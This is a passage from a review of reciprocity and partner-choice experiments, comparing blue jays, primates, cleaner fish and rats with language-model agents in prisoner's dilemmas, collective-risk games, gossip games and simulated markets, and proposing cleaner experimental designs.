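Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had eight blue jays play for food pellets. A jay got 4 pellets when both birds cooperated, 6 when it alone defected, 2 when both defected and none when it alone cooperated. Its partner was another jay, trained to hop to whichever perch lit up, so a computer could make it play tit-for-tat or defect every time. The researchers also varied whether the food dropped after every play or piled up in a transparent box until the fourth.

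The delay was meant to counteract the jays' impatience. By defecting, a jay that has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner can get 6 pellets immediately instead of 4. Over four plays, however, steady cooperation earns 16 pellets, while steady defection earns 12 in the first four plays (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) and 8 in every four after that. If the food arrives only after the fourth play, defecting no longer brings a quicker reward.

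Before each condition, the researchers used payoffs that rewarded cooperation until the jay cooperated at least 80% of the time. They then switched to the prisoner's dilemma and recorded about 1,000 free choices. Against a constant defector, cooperation fell towards zero whether the food came immediately or accumulated. Cooperation stayed high only when the partner played tit-for-tat and the food accumulated. With tit-for-tat and immediate food, three jays kept cooperating and the other five gradually stopped.

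This is good evidence that the jays' cooperation depended on what it would earn them, but weaker evidence that they reciprocated, because the best reply to tit-for-tat here is to keep cooperating. When the food piled up, the jays cooperated 76% of the time after mutual cooperation and 59% after only their partner had defected, whereas a tit-for-tat player would never cooperate after its partner defected. Measured with the contrasts used for language models, the jays' reciprocity was 0.21 when the food piled up and 0.17 when it didn't, and their persistence was 0.15 and 0.29. Letting the food pile up hardly changed how much the jays responded to their partner's last move, and mostly made them more willing to cooperate again after defecting.

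Even 0.21 may be too high, because the figures combine jays that cooperated a lot with jays that cooperated little. The partner's last move copied the jay's own move from one play earlier, so a jay whose partner had just cooperated was often a jay that cooperated a lot. The experiment also had no condition in which a machine followed the same rule without a second bird, so the jays may have learned about perches and pellets without treating the other jay as a partner.

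Stevens and Stephens (2004), in *The economic basis of cooperation*, let both jays in a pair choose freely and changed the payoffs instead. Four pairs played each of three games for 1,700 trials. The table shows how many pellets one bird received and how often both birds cooperated in the last third of the trials.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only this bird cooperates | Only this bird defects | Both defect | Mutual cooperation |
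|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is free | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 54% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5% |
| Nothing to gain from mutual cooperation | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6% |

Reciprocity could earn the jays more food in the prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators get 3 pellets each and two defectors get 2 each. It couldn't in the last game, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection earn the same amount. The jays rarely cooperated in either game. They cooperated much more when they lost no food by it, so the immediate loss evidently mattered more to them than any later gain. But this doesn't show that jays can't respond to later gains, because their partners seldom provided any.

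Stevens and Stephens also found that jays cooperated more often after their partner had cooperated, and took this as a sign of contingency. But they did not account for the jay's own last move in that comparison. In the game where cooperation was free, a jay that had just cooperated did so again 88% of the time if its partner had also cooperated and 83% of the time if its partner had defected. A jay that had just defected cooperated 31% of the time if its partner had cooperated and 39% of the time if its partner had also defected. The partner's last move made little difference after accounting for the jay's own. The jays could see each other, and the second to choose tended to match the first, so this matching and the jays' tendency to repeat their own moves could together explain most of the pattern.

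Stevens and Hauser concluded from the jay experiments that cooperation appeared only in special circumstances, and without strategies like tit-for-tat. Bautista and Martín later found that coal tits didn't cooperate even in a weakened version of the game. Stevens and Hauser's conclusion is a fair reading of how the birds behaved, but the special circumstances also show that the prospect of a return can sustain cooperation in an animal that otherwise stops cooperating.

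### Paying to prevent a disaster that can't happen

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested language models in a game where contributing is sometimes pointless. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then everyone sees what each player paid. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose their remaining money with a probability the researchers set and announced.

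An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster, for an average of 40(1 − *p*). The two payoffs are equal when *p* is one half. To maximize its average payoff, a group should pay nothing when *p* is below one half and exactly the target when *p* is above it. At zero risk, a player who pays loses money without benefiting anyone else.

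The researchers filled all six places with copies of one model and ran ten games at each of 11 risk levels. The table shows the average amount each copy paid over a whole game. For the last column, the prompt used more neutral wording and said that only the player's own cash mattered.

| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | No risk, selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 |
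| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models paid even when there was no risk, and the fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid the same at 10% risk as at 90%. People, by contrast, respond to the size of the risk. In the original human experiment with these rules, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

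The models' indifference to risk wasn't simply a failure to understand the payoffs. In separate calls during some of the games, the researchers asked one player whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target would earn more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. At 10% risk, these three nearly always said that paying nothing would earn more, yet the players who gave those answers paid an average of 20.1 units. At 90% risk they paid 20.3. (Qwen always said that paying nothing was better, and Grok usually did.)

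Concern for the group doesn't easily explain this. If five players each pay 20 at 10% risk and the sixth pays nothing, the sixth can expect 36 units instead of 20, while the others can each expect 18 instead of 20. The group's expected total rises from 120 to 126. An agent could still pay because it thinks everyone should contribute equally, or because it badly wants to avoid ending up with nothing. Zero risk is the clearer test, because neither a dislike of risk nor concern for the others' money can explain paying then.

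Even there, the models may have been trying to follow the prompt as they understood it. It never stated the player's goal, but it required the group to reach the target, called the pool a "climate account" and hinted twice at an equal split. At zero risk, replacing the moral language with neutral terms made little difference, so those words weren't the main cause, but telling the models that only their own cash mattered made Claude and Gemini almost stop paying. Both still paid about 20 units at 10% risk. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that clearly responded to the size of the risk. With the same instruction, it paid 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. Huynh and colleagues didn't try a prompt that told the models to maximise the group's payoff, so we can't tell whether payments fell because the models had a clear goal or because that goal was selfish.

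### Responding to partners without repaying them

Huynh and colleagues also grouped one model with five scripted partners that paid a fixed amount every round. The last column below shows the model's average payment after its payments could no longer affect the outcome, in games where its partners paid either nothing or 4 per round.

| Model | Partners pay nothing | Partners pay 2 per round | Partners pay 4 per round | Paid once the outcome was settled |
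|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 13.7 |

For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69 to 92% of the variation in payments, while the risk explained at most 5%, even including its interaction with partner type. An agent that repays generosity should pay most when its partners are most generous, but none of these four models did. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid less when their partners gave 4 than when their partners gave 2, because the pool would fill without them. Qwen paid most when its partners gave nothing. Measuring only how strongly a model responded to its partners would have missed that it often responded in the opposite direction from reciprocity.

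The drop in contributions alongside partners that paid nothing looks like reciprocity, with the models withholding help from free-riders, but they may instead have given up because the target was becoming unreachable. Testing the models with scripted partners that pay too little but leave the target within reach would help distinguish these explanations.

Qwen and Grok kept paying long after the outcome was settled. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, since the prompt listed past payments without adding them up. It is still the study's clearest evidence of payments that didn't depend on any benefit.

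The scripted games couldn't show whether a model would pay more to earn a return, because no partner ever changed its behaviour in response. One kind of partner was supposed to copy the group, paying the allowed amount closest to the average of what the other five players had just paid. Four of those five were scripted and started at 2, so the average was 1.6, 2 or 2.4, depending on whether the model paid 0, 2 or 4. The closest allowed amount was 2 in every case, so the copying partners behaved exactly like partners that always paid 2.

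### Shorter games and different payoffs

To test whether models adjust to the prospect of a return, Pal and colleagues told them the chance that the game would end after each round (1%, 10%, 20% or 50%) and repeated their questions about the previous round. As the chance of ending rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro became less willing to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 became less willing to return to cooperation after defecting. Both changes are in the expected direction. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B didn't change.

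Only the 50% condition is a demanding test, because with these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, and it was 80% or more in the other conditions. Llama's behaviour is defensible even at 50%, because its answers followed grim trigger, a strategy that defects in every round after the partner's first defection. When both players use grim trigger, neither gains by defecting unless the chance of another round is below one half.

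Claude's rule of defecting only after being exploited is harder to defend. Against a constant defector, it would alternate between cooperation and defection. The defector would earn 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, averaging 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, any chance that the game will end makes defecting more profitable than cooperating. Claude's rule depends on the partner's behaviour, but Claude didn't adjust it when exploitation became more tempting.

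For two models, mentioning a chance that the game would end mattered more than the size of that chance. Llama's answers were fairly forgiving when the prompt said only that the game would last several rounds, but unforgiving when it gave any chance of ending, and equally so from 1% to 50%. GPT-4o became more forgiving, moving from strict grim trigger towards win-stay-lose-shift. A researcher who tested only the original prompt and the 50% version could have mistaken these responses to the wording for responses to the incentive.

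Pal and colleagues also varied the cost of cooperation, *x*, from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10, and mutual defection gave each *x*. A lone defector got 10 + *x*, and a lone cooperator got 0. The blue jays' three games fit on the same scale if we scale their payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 10. Free cooperation is then at *x* = 0, their prisoner's dilemma is at about 6.7, and the game with nothing to gain is at 10.

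As the cost rose, GPT-5 cooperated less, until it almost always defected. GPT-4o and Gemini moved from win-stay-lose-shift to grim trigger. Llama always cooperated when the cost was zero and became more selective once there was a cost, as we would expect of a reciprocator. Claude kept the same rule at every cost below 10 and switched to tit-for-tat at 10. Two copies of Claude would therefore cooperate forever in the game where the jays almost entirely stopped cooperating, though they would score the same if they both defected.

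### Single rounds and changing partners

The prospect of a return seems to matter more in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CoopEval* used four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and told every model to maximise its own points. In single rounds, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game. Average scores were about eight times as high when the same players met repeatedly.

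This is a large change in the direction that reciprocity predicts, and the models' written reasoning in repeated games often mentioned influencing the other player. But the repeated version also has a longer prompt with a history of moves, which might lead a model to draw on well-known advice about repeated games. Changing only the chance of another round is a cleaner test. Tewolde and colleagues did this in the prisoner's dilemma, with chances of 70%, 80% and 90%, and found no difference when the players stayed together.

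With these payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is worthwhile whenever another round is at least 50% likely. A selfish player should therefore cooperate in all three conditions, so the result isn't a failure to respond to incentives. To find out whether the probability matters, researchers would have to lower it below 50%, perhaps to 30%, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

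Scores were lower when the models met new partners each round, even though they could see what each partner had done recently. When they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average score fell from 0.321 to 0.227, where 1 is full cooperation. The drop is odd because the extra information should have helped the models distinguish partners that cheat from partners that punish cheaters. These reputation systems became more effective when the chance of another round was lowered, which is the opposite of what expected returns would predict.

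The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Only first-round partners had no record, so the difference could come from a general tendency to cooperate more at the start rather than from the reverse of indirect reciprocity. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected 80 to 100% of the time. They may therefore have been using reputation mainly to avoid bad partners.

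In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, using language models instead of people. In the original, people cooperated 9% of the time in single rounds, 27% when another round was 50% likely and 38% when it was 75% likely. A 75% chance gives four rounds on average, but people who knew there would be exactly four cooperated only 21% of the time, so the uncertain ending mattered as well as the length. The language models, which are now old, also cooperated more when future rounds were possible, but responded less flexibly than people.

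### Famous games and hidden cues

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model might recognise it and repeat the standard advice, which is to defect if the game is played once and reciprocate if it is repeated. An agent that had weighed the incentives would make the same choices. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that it may be overrepresented in the models' training data, though it is also the simplest of the four games.

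One precaution is to remove the game's name and usual wording, as Pal and colleagues did by calling the moves L and R. But their first experiment used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could easily recognise. The less familiar payoffs in their cost experiment disguise the game better. Huynh and colleagues originally told the models that they were in a "collective-risk social dilemma". Four of the five models still contributed at zero risk under a neutral prompt without this name, so the name can't have been the main reason they contributed.

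A more revealing experiment would keep the game's familiar appearance but change the best move. For example, each player could get 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. Cooperation is then better whatever the partner does. A model that defects in a single round of this game may be responding to its resemblance to a prisoner's dilemma rather than to the payoffs.

Tewolde and colleagues included a similar game, a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but is risky with anyone else. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better outcome, mutual cooperation. Caution or habit, as well as temptation, may therefore partly explain their defections in other games.

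Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Huynh and colleagues rewrote their prompt twice without changing the rules. One version reduced Grok's average payment from 35.1 units to 20.6. Removing the two hints about an equal split raised Qwen's average from 18.4 to 34.7, although anyone could work out the split from the target. These changes are much larger than the effect of risk on most of the models. These results and the models' response to rescaled penalties show why one prompt isn't enough to establish how an agent responds to incentives.

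Some changes of wording also change the goal, so they shouldn't count as tests of wording alone. When Pal and colleagues added an instruction to exploit the other agent, all five models switched to constant defection. More surprisingly, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defected when told to maximise their own points, even though constant defection against a tit-for-tat partner would soon earn 1 point per round instead of 3. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models a similar instruction and still saw a lot of cooperation in repeated games. The difference may be because most of their models reasoned before choosing, while those of Pal and colleagues had to answer with a single letter.

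### What happens in the last round

Pal and colleagues told their five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, so a selfish player had no reason to cooperate in the tenth. In all its games, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The other four models cooperated to the end. GPT-5 therefore seems to have taken the end of the game into account.

However, a drop in the last round doesn't always come from a lack of future returns. In the disaster game, Qwen usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. With five partners that always paid 2, this made the group miss the target by 2 units in 47 of 50 games. When missing the target carried a 90% risk of losing all remaining units, the final payment would have left Qwen with a guaranteed 20 units. Skipping it left Qwen with a 10% chance of keeping 22, worth 2.2 on average. Qwen skipped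 the payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so its choice seems to have depended on the round number rather than the consequences.

Cooperation in the last round is just as ambiguous. An agent may cooperate out of habit, because it thinks cooperation is fair, or because it wants to repay a partner that has treated it well. Repayment is still reciprocity, because the agent's help depends on the help it received, even though it doesn't depend on future payoffs. Experimenters can recognise it by varying how the partner behaves before the last round.

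| Reason for cooperating | Earlier rounds, partner has cooperated | Last round, partner has cooperated | Last round, partner has defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be repaid later | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| To repay past help | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Habit or a general preference for cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

GPT-5 fits the first row, although it might have learned from textbooks that players should defect in the last round. The other four models could fit either of the other rows, because none of their partners defected before round ten. A scripted partner that defected in round nine would help distinguish those two rows. A second test should have the partner defect earlier and then cooperate again, because an agent that only copies the last move would look grateful in the first test.

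## Experiments in which agents choose their partners

In most of the games described so far, players could not leave their partners, so an agent could respond to a bad partner only by cooperating less. Many animals and people would leave instead, so an experiment that prevents leaving can miss their reciprocity entirely.

Suppose an agent cooperates in every round but leaves any partner that defects. If it can't leave, it will cooperate even after a defection and look like an unconditional cooperator. With the usual payoffs, a partner that always defects would then get 5 points every round. If the agent can leave, the defector gets 5 points once and has to find another cooperator. If finding one takes a round in which it earns nothing, it averages 2.5 points per round, less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating. A defector that finds new cooperators instantly still gets 5 points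 every round, so leaving deters defection only if the defector loses points while replacing a partner.

### Biological markets

Hammerstein, who criticized the standard models for simply assuming that partners stay together, had earlier worked with Ronald Noë on a theory without that assumption. Their biological market theory, from the mid-1990s, treats animals as traders. As *Supply and Demand Determine the Market Value of Access to Infants* explains, some animals offer a service or commodity, others choose among them, and animals on the same side of the trade try to outbid each other. How much an animal must give for a service should therefore depend on how many animals offer it and how many want it.

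Contrary to what tit-for-tat predicts, a partner in a market may give exactly as much as before and get less in return because somebody else now offers the same thing.

Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues (2009), in *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers*, tested this with two groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa. They gave each group a food container that only one low-ranking female could open. According to National Geographic's *Monkeynomics*, the monkeys could see pieces of apple through a plastic mesh but couldn't reach them. Once she opened the container, the whole group could eat. The researchers recorded who groomed her and whom she groomed in the hour afterwards, and found that she received more grooming, relative to what she gave, than before. They then added a second container that another low-ranking female could open. In both groups, the second provider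 gained too, and the first lost part of her gain.

The first provider's loss is the more informative result, because she could still open her container. But both groups got a second provider, so there was no control group to show whether the first one's gain would have faded anyway. It is also unclear what the groomers got in exchange for grooming her. A low-ranking female can hardly keep the rest of the group away from the apple, and she probably wanted some herself. If she would have opened the container whether or not anyone groomed her, the grooming may have been pseudoreciprocity.

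Control over food can also attract aggression. Blersch, Vandeleest and colleagues (2024), in *What you have, not who you know*, trained one female rhesus macaque of average rank to pull a lever on a food box, which the researchers then opened by remote control. Over four weeks, observers recorded others grooming her 22 times, up from 12 in the previous four weeks, and 36 acts of aggression against her, up from 10. The grooming she gave changed little. She spent less time near other monkeys than before, so the extra grooming didn't come from having more company. However, the study trained only one animal, and her gain in grooming wasn't clearly outside the group's normal variation.

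### Leaving and retaliating in the same animals

Schino and Aureli point out that tests of market theory, including the vervet experiment, have mostly looked for effects of supply and demand without separating partner choice from partner control. *Food transfers in capuchin monkeys* (Sabbatini, Visalberghi and Schino, 2012) came closer to separating them, with the capuchins that shared food in pairs and in threes. In threes, where a monkey could let either of two partners take its food, existing bonds mattered more than recent sharing.

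Schino and Aureli calculated effect sizes using unpublished data from the same experiment. In threes, the effect size was 0.289 for partner choice and 0.194 for partner control. Squaring these correlations shows that they account for about 8% and 4% of the variation, so most of the monkeys' behaviour remains unexplained. We would expect the weaker response to recent sharing in threes if animals that can choose partners have less need to retaliate. But a capuchin may prefer an old companion for reasons unrelated to food it once received, so the effect size for partner choice isn't purely a measure of reciprocity.

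Cleaner fish and their clients show a similar trade-off. Clients that can reach several cleaning stations typically leave after a cleaner bites them, while clients that can reach only one typically chase the cleaner. Market theory predicts that cleaners should serve the mobile clients first, because a client that can go elsewhere won't wait, and Redouan Bshary's observations on reefs support this. But the two kinds of client usually belong to different species, so they may differ in other ways that matter to a cleaner.

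Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, modelled how a client's threat of leaving should affect a cleaner's cheating within a single visit. A client with need *k* gains *k* − *t* from further cleaning at time *t*, because fewer parasites remain over time. Cheating at level *x* reduces this gain to *k* − *t* − *x*, and the client leaves when the gain reaches zero. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the cleaner cheats at level 0.3. At the start of the visit, the client's gain is 0.2, so it stays. At time 0.3, the same cheating would make the gain −0.1, so the client would leave. Cleaners should therefore cheat less as a visit continues.

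Two species of cleaner did so, on the reef and in the laboratory. There the "client" was a plastic plate holding prawn and a mixture containing fish flakes, which the cleaners liked less. The experimenters could remove the plate when a cleaner ate prawn. In the model, a cleaner and client never meet again, or don't remember each other if they do. The partner's ability to leave can thus stop an agent from cheating even if the agent pays no attention to how that partner treated it before. Good behaviour towards a partner that is free to leave is therefore weak evidence that an agent reciprocates. If the partner leaves because it was cheated, that is much better evidence that the partner reciprocates.

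The clearest comparison of leaving and retaliating comes from baboons. Formaux, Sperber and colleagues (2023), in *Guinea baboons are strategic cooperators*, gave 18 baboons free access to pairs of touchscreens over 95 days of testing. When two baboons used neighbouring screens, a computer randomly picked one of the animals to choose between symbols. One symbol gave both animals a few grains of wheat, and another fed only the chooser. Either baboon could leave at any time to pair up with another or work alone.

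Eight of the 18 baboons learned to feed their partners reliably. These eight adjusted when the researchers swapped the meanings of the symbols, but none of the 18 did so when the neighbouring screen was empty. By the end of this phase, the eight were feeding their partners 98% of the time, and whether the partner had just fed them made no clear difference. However, they changed partners more often after a partner made a selfish choice, and this tendency was stronger in them than in the other ten. With a fixed partner, they could not have shown this tendency and would have looked like unconditional cooperators.

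The researchers then gradually removed the chooser's own reward, so that it could feed only its partner or nobody. Two baboons that always fed each other would now each eat in only half the trials. The eight baboons were then more likely to feed a partner that had just fed them. They also broke off 13% of trials, up from 7%, often when it was their turn to choose, and tended to change partners afterwards. They had used partner choice from the start, and added partner control when cooperation became less rewarding.

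The baboons' changes of partner may not all have been responses to selfishness. The researchers counted a change whenever a baboon's next trial was with a different partner, even if the selfish partner had been the one to leave. A baboon might also walk away from a screen that had just failed to feed it, whatever the reason. A yoked control, in which the computer sometimes withheld food without any choice by the partner, would show how much of the leaving was a response to the partner.

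### Punishing and leaving in people

*To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) found that people base leaving a partner and retaliating on different things, so an experimenter can't measure one in place of the other. One player, the Roller, divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The "fair" die had a two-thirds chance of splitting the money equally and a one-third chance of giving it all to the Roller. The "selfish" die reversed these chances. A Roller could therefore choose the fair die and still end up with everything.

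The other player, the Responder, said in advance how they would react to each combination of die and result. Some Responders could add up to $2 to the Roller's earnings or take up to $2 away. Others could keep the same Roller for a second round or switch to a new one.

| Responders who took account of | Punishing or rewarding | Staying or switching |
|---|---|---|
| The Roller's choice of die | 14 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
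| The result of the roll | 14 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

Martin and Cushman suggest that punishment serves to teach, and that even an accident is a chance to teach someone to be more careful. Leaving a partner serves to avoid future losses, which intentions predict better than outcomes do. In this game, a Roller who keeps using the fair die gives the Responder an average of $1.33 per round, and one who keeps using the selfish die gives $0.67. Once the Responder knows which die the Roller chose, the result of the roll doesn't help predict the next round.

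However, the two groups differed in more than the kind of response. Responders who could punish could do so for free, by any amount up to $2, in a game with no second round. Those who could switch partners could only stay or leave, and mild resentment of bad luck might affect the amount a Responder chose without being strong enough to end a partnership. In a pilot with two rounds, Responders hardly punished or rewarded because they feared retaliation. Experimenters studying how an agent reacts to accidental defections should still record both punishment and switching, because an agent might punish an accident but stay with its partner.

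### Preferring a partner for some other reason

An agent that returns to a past helper may be choosing it because it is able, familiar or cheap. An experiment with rats shows how hard it is to rule out such reasons. In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024) confined a female rat in a transparent tube. One partner could open the door, and the two rats then pulled in a tray of food together. For another partner, the researchers locked the door, so that partner could not free her but could pull in food for itself. Three hours after the last of these sessions, she met both partners in a cage where getting the food took two rats. She made 48% more joint pulls with the partner that had freed her, and started pulling with it sooner.

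The rats may have been repaying their rescuers, or they may have worked better with them because the two had practised pulling together, while the other partner had practised alone. Engelhardt and colleagues found that the number of earlier joint pulls didn't predict the number in the test, which counts against the practice explanation, though pairs with more practice did pull at shorter intervals. They accept that only a new design could fully separate repayment from practice. The partner that didn't help had been unable to, so the preference doesn't show that rats respond to a refusal.

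In a second experiment, rats showed no preference for sisters over unrelated cagemates. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a preference as large as the one for rescuers, so we can't yet conclude that past help matters more to these rats than kinship.

With AI agents, an experimenter can vary ability and willingness separately. Suppose a coding agent must choose between two reviewers. Reviewer A finds 8 bugs in each review and has accepted 5 of the agent's last 10 requests. Reviewer B finds 5 bugs in each review and has accepted 8 of 10. Both average 4 bugs per request, so an agent that chooses only by average results has no reason to prefer either.

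If the agent consistently picks B, it may be rewarding willingness, or it may prefer the more reliable option. The experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling other copies of the agent that server failures caused the missing reviews. The other reviewer would then be just as unreliable, but would not have refused. If the preference for B shrinks, the agent was responding to the refusals. The flycatcher experiment similarly compared a neighbour that seemed unwilling to help with one that was absent.

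Familiarity and price are easier to control. The agent should have met both partners equally often, both should charge the same, and the experimenter should swap their names in half the trials. Group labels need particular care, because agents often favour their own group when handing out points, and this could be mistaken for loyalty to past partners. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight language-model agents in two arbitrarily named groups handed out points for ten rounds. When the researchers scripted the history so that group members had treated everyone equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. When the history showed members favouring the other group, all 15 models did the same. The models also applied what they had seen to strangers with the same label. Information about an individual's conduct could override the label, but only in models that could keep track of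 it.

### Reputation, gossip and markets among AI agents

Few experiments have let language models choose their partners freely. Researchers have more often assigned partners and shown the models each partner's record, as in the reputation games of Tewolde and colleagues.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced the official record with gossip. In each round of their game, a program paired agents at random, and one agent in each pair could give up an amount *c* to give the other a larger amount *b*. The two then switched roles and moved to new partners, and no pair met twice. After each decision, the receiver posted a public message about the giver in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

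Gossip can make it worthwhile to give even though the receiver never returns the favor. Suppose everyone gives only to agents that have never refused. An agent that gives loses *c* now and receives *b* in the next round, when it is the receiver. If a reward in the next round is worth *γ* times as much as one now, giving is worthwhile when *γb* ≥ *c*, or *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*. Without gossip, nobody else learns what the agent did, so a selfish agent should never give.

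Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything in the open-ended version of the game, as the theory predicts. With gossip, the eight models gave between 60% and 100% of the time. They generally gave less when future rewards were worth less. When the researchers added an agent that always refused to give and never gossiped, the others gave it less and less.

This is good evidence that the models' help depended on what they heard about a partner. Zhu and colleagues call the refusals ostracism, but the program assigned the partners, so an agent could refuse to help a defector yet could not avoid meeting it. The messages also combined a report of the partner's conduct with a judgement of it, so a model may have been following a recommendation rather than assessing the conduct. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't explain which was good, cooperation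 dropped sharply. Showing models the same facts in different tones would help separate the effect of the conduct from that of the advice.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 to simulate markets in which buyers could choose among sellers. Each market had four sellers and four buyers and lasted 16 rounds. A buyer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. An expensive treatment solved both, and a cheap one solved only the small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stayed out of the market collected 1.6. In some markets the sellers kept the same names throughout, so a buyer could avoid one that had cheated it, while in others the names changed every round.

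Sellers told to maximise their own earnings almost always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer cheated this way gets its problem solved half the time, so at a price of 4 it earns an average of 5 − 4 = 1, less than it would earn by staying out. Yet from the fourth round on, almost all buyers entered the market. Over the whole game, the four buyers together earned an average of $55 when they could identify the sellers and $160 when they couldn't, compared with the $102 they could have had by staying out. When sellers had no stated goal, buyers earned $184 when they could identify them and $103 when they couldn't, so being able to recognise a seller had no consistent effect on buyers' earnings.

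Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked mainly at prices and did not discipline dishonest sellers. The buyers' willingness to stay in a losing market supports this. But the study is a weaker test of whether buyers would choose an honest seller over a cheat, because all four sellers in a market had the same instructions and mostly behaved alike, and if every seller cheats, the buyer's best choice is the cheapest one.

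Scripted sellers would make the test fairer. One seller could charge a flat price of 5 and always solve the problem, leaving the buyer with 5. Another could charge 4 and always give the cheap treatment, leaving the buyer with an average of 1. A buyer that keeps choosing the cheaper seller after several failed treatments is following price, while one that switches to the honest seller is responding to results. The experimenter would then have to vary the reason for the failures to find out whether the buyer was also responding to the seller's honesty.

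### Direct studies of partner selection

Reinforcement learning researchers, who train agents by trial and error, have studied partner selection in simpler programs. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) compares four rules from this literature. Under "Out-for-Tat", two players stay together only if both cooperated, and under its reverse, only if both defected. Of the other two rules, one always keeps the pair together and the other always splits it.

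In these simulations, the researchers impose the rule and the agents learn only whether to cooperate. The rule alone can produce what looks like reciprocity. Suppose half the agents always cooperate, half always defect, and Out-for-Tat breaks up every pair except those made up of two cooperators. Cooperators will soon be paired almost entirely with each other, and an agent's cooperation will closely match its partner's, even though no agent has responded to what its partner did. Such a simulation can show that partner selection rewards cooperation, but not that the agents would leave a defector if they could choose.

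Language models have chosen their partners in a few studies. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), small models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in two teams of three and could end a match to move on to a new opponent. The study didn't explore partner selection in depth, and there were so few opponents that an agent that left one would soon have run out of others.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) placed agents based on four small models in a network and let them change partners as part of the game. After each round, a program randomly picked another agent for an agent to consider. If the two were linked, the agent decided whether to keep or drop the link, and if not, whether to add one. Because the selection is random, a researcher can compare how often agents drop neighbours that cooperated and neighbours that defected, without worrying that the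 agents considered only their worst neighbours. But an agent that sees one candidate at a time can't seek out the best partner available, so the design is better suited to studying rejection than competition between partners.

### Crossing fixed and free pairing

A better experiment would give the same agent the same partner, with and without the option to leave, and vary what it gets by leaving. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it could work like this:

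1. A scripted partner plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds. In half the games it then defects for good, and in the other half it carries on as before.
2. In the free condition, the agent can leave after any round and collect a fixed payment for every round that remains. The partner then gets nothing more. In the fixed condition, the prompt mentions the same payment but says that the agent can't take it.
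3. The payment is 0.5, 2 or 4 points per round, and the agent knows which.
4. The experimenter records separately whether the agent cooperates and whether it leaves, and runs each combination with many fresh copies and several wordings.

A payoff of 0.5 is less than the 1 earned from mutual defection, while a payoff of 2 falls between that and the 3 earned from mutual cooperation. The table shows how different agents should behave at these two levels.

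| Agent | Fixed, partner defects | Payment of 0.5, partner defects | Payment of 2, partner defects | Payment of 2, partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator that never leaves | Cooperates | Stays and cooperates | Stays and cooperates | Stays and cooperates |
| Uses partner control only | Defects | Stays and defects | Stays and defects | Stays and cooperates |
| Uses partner choice only | Cooperates | Leaves | Leaves | Stays and cooperates |
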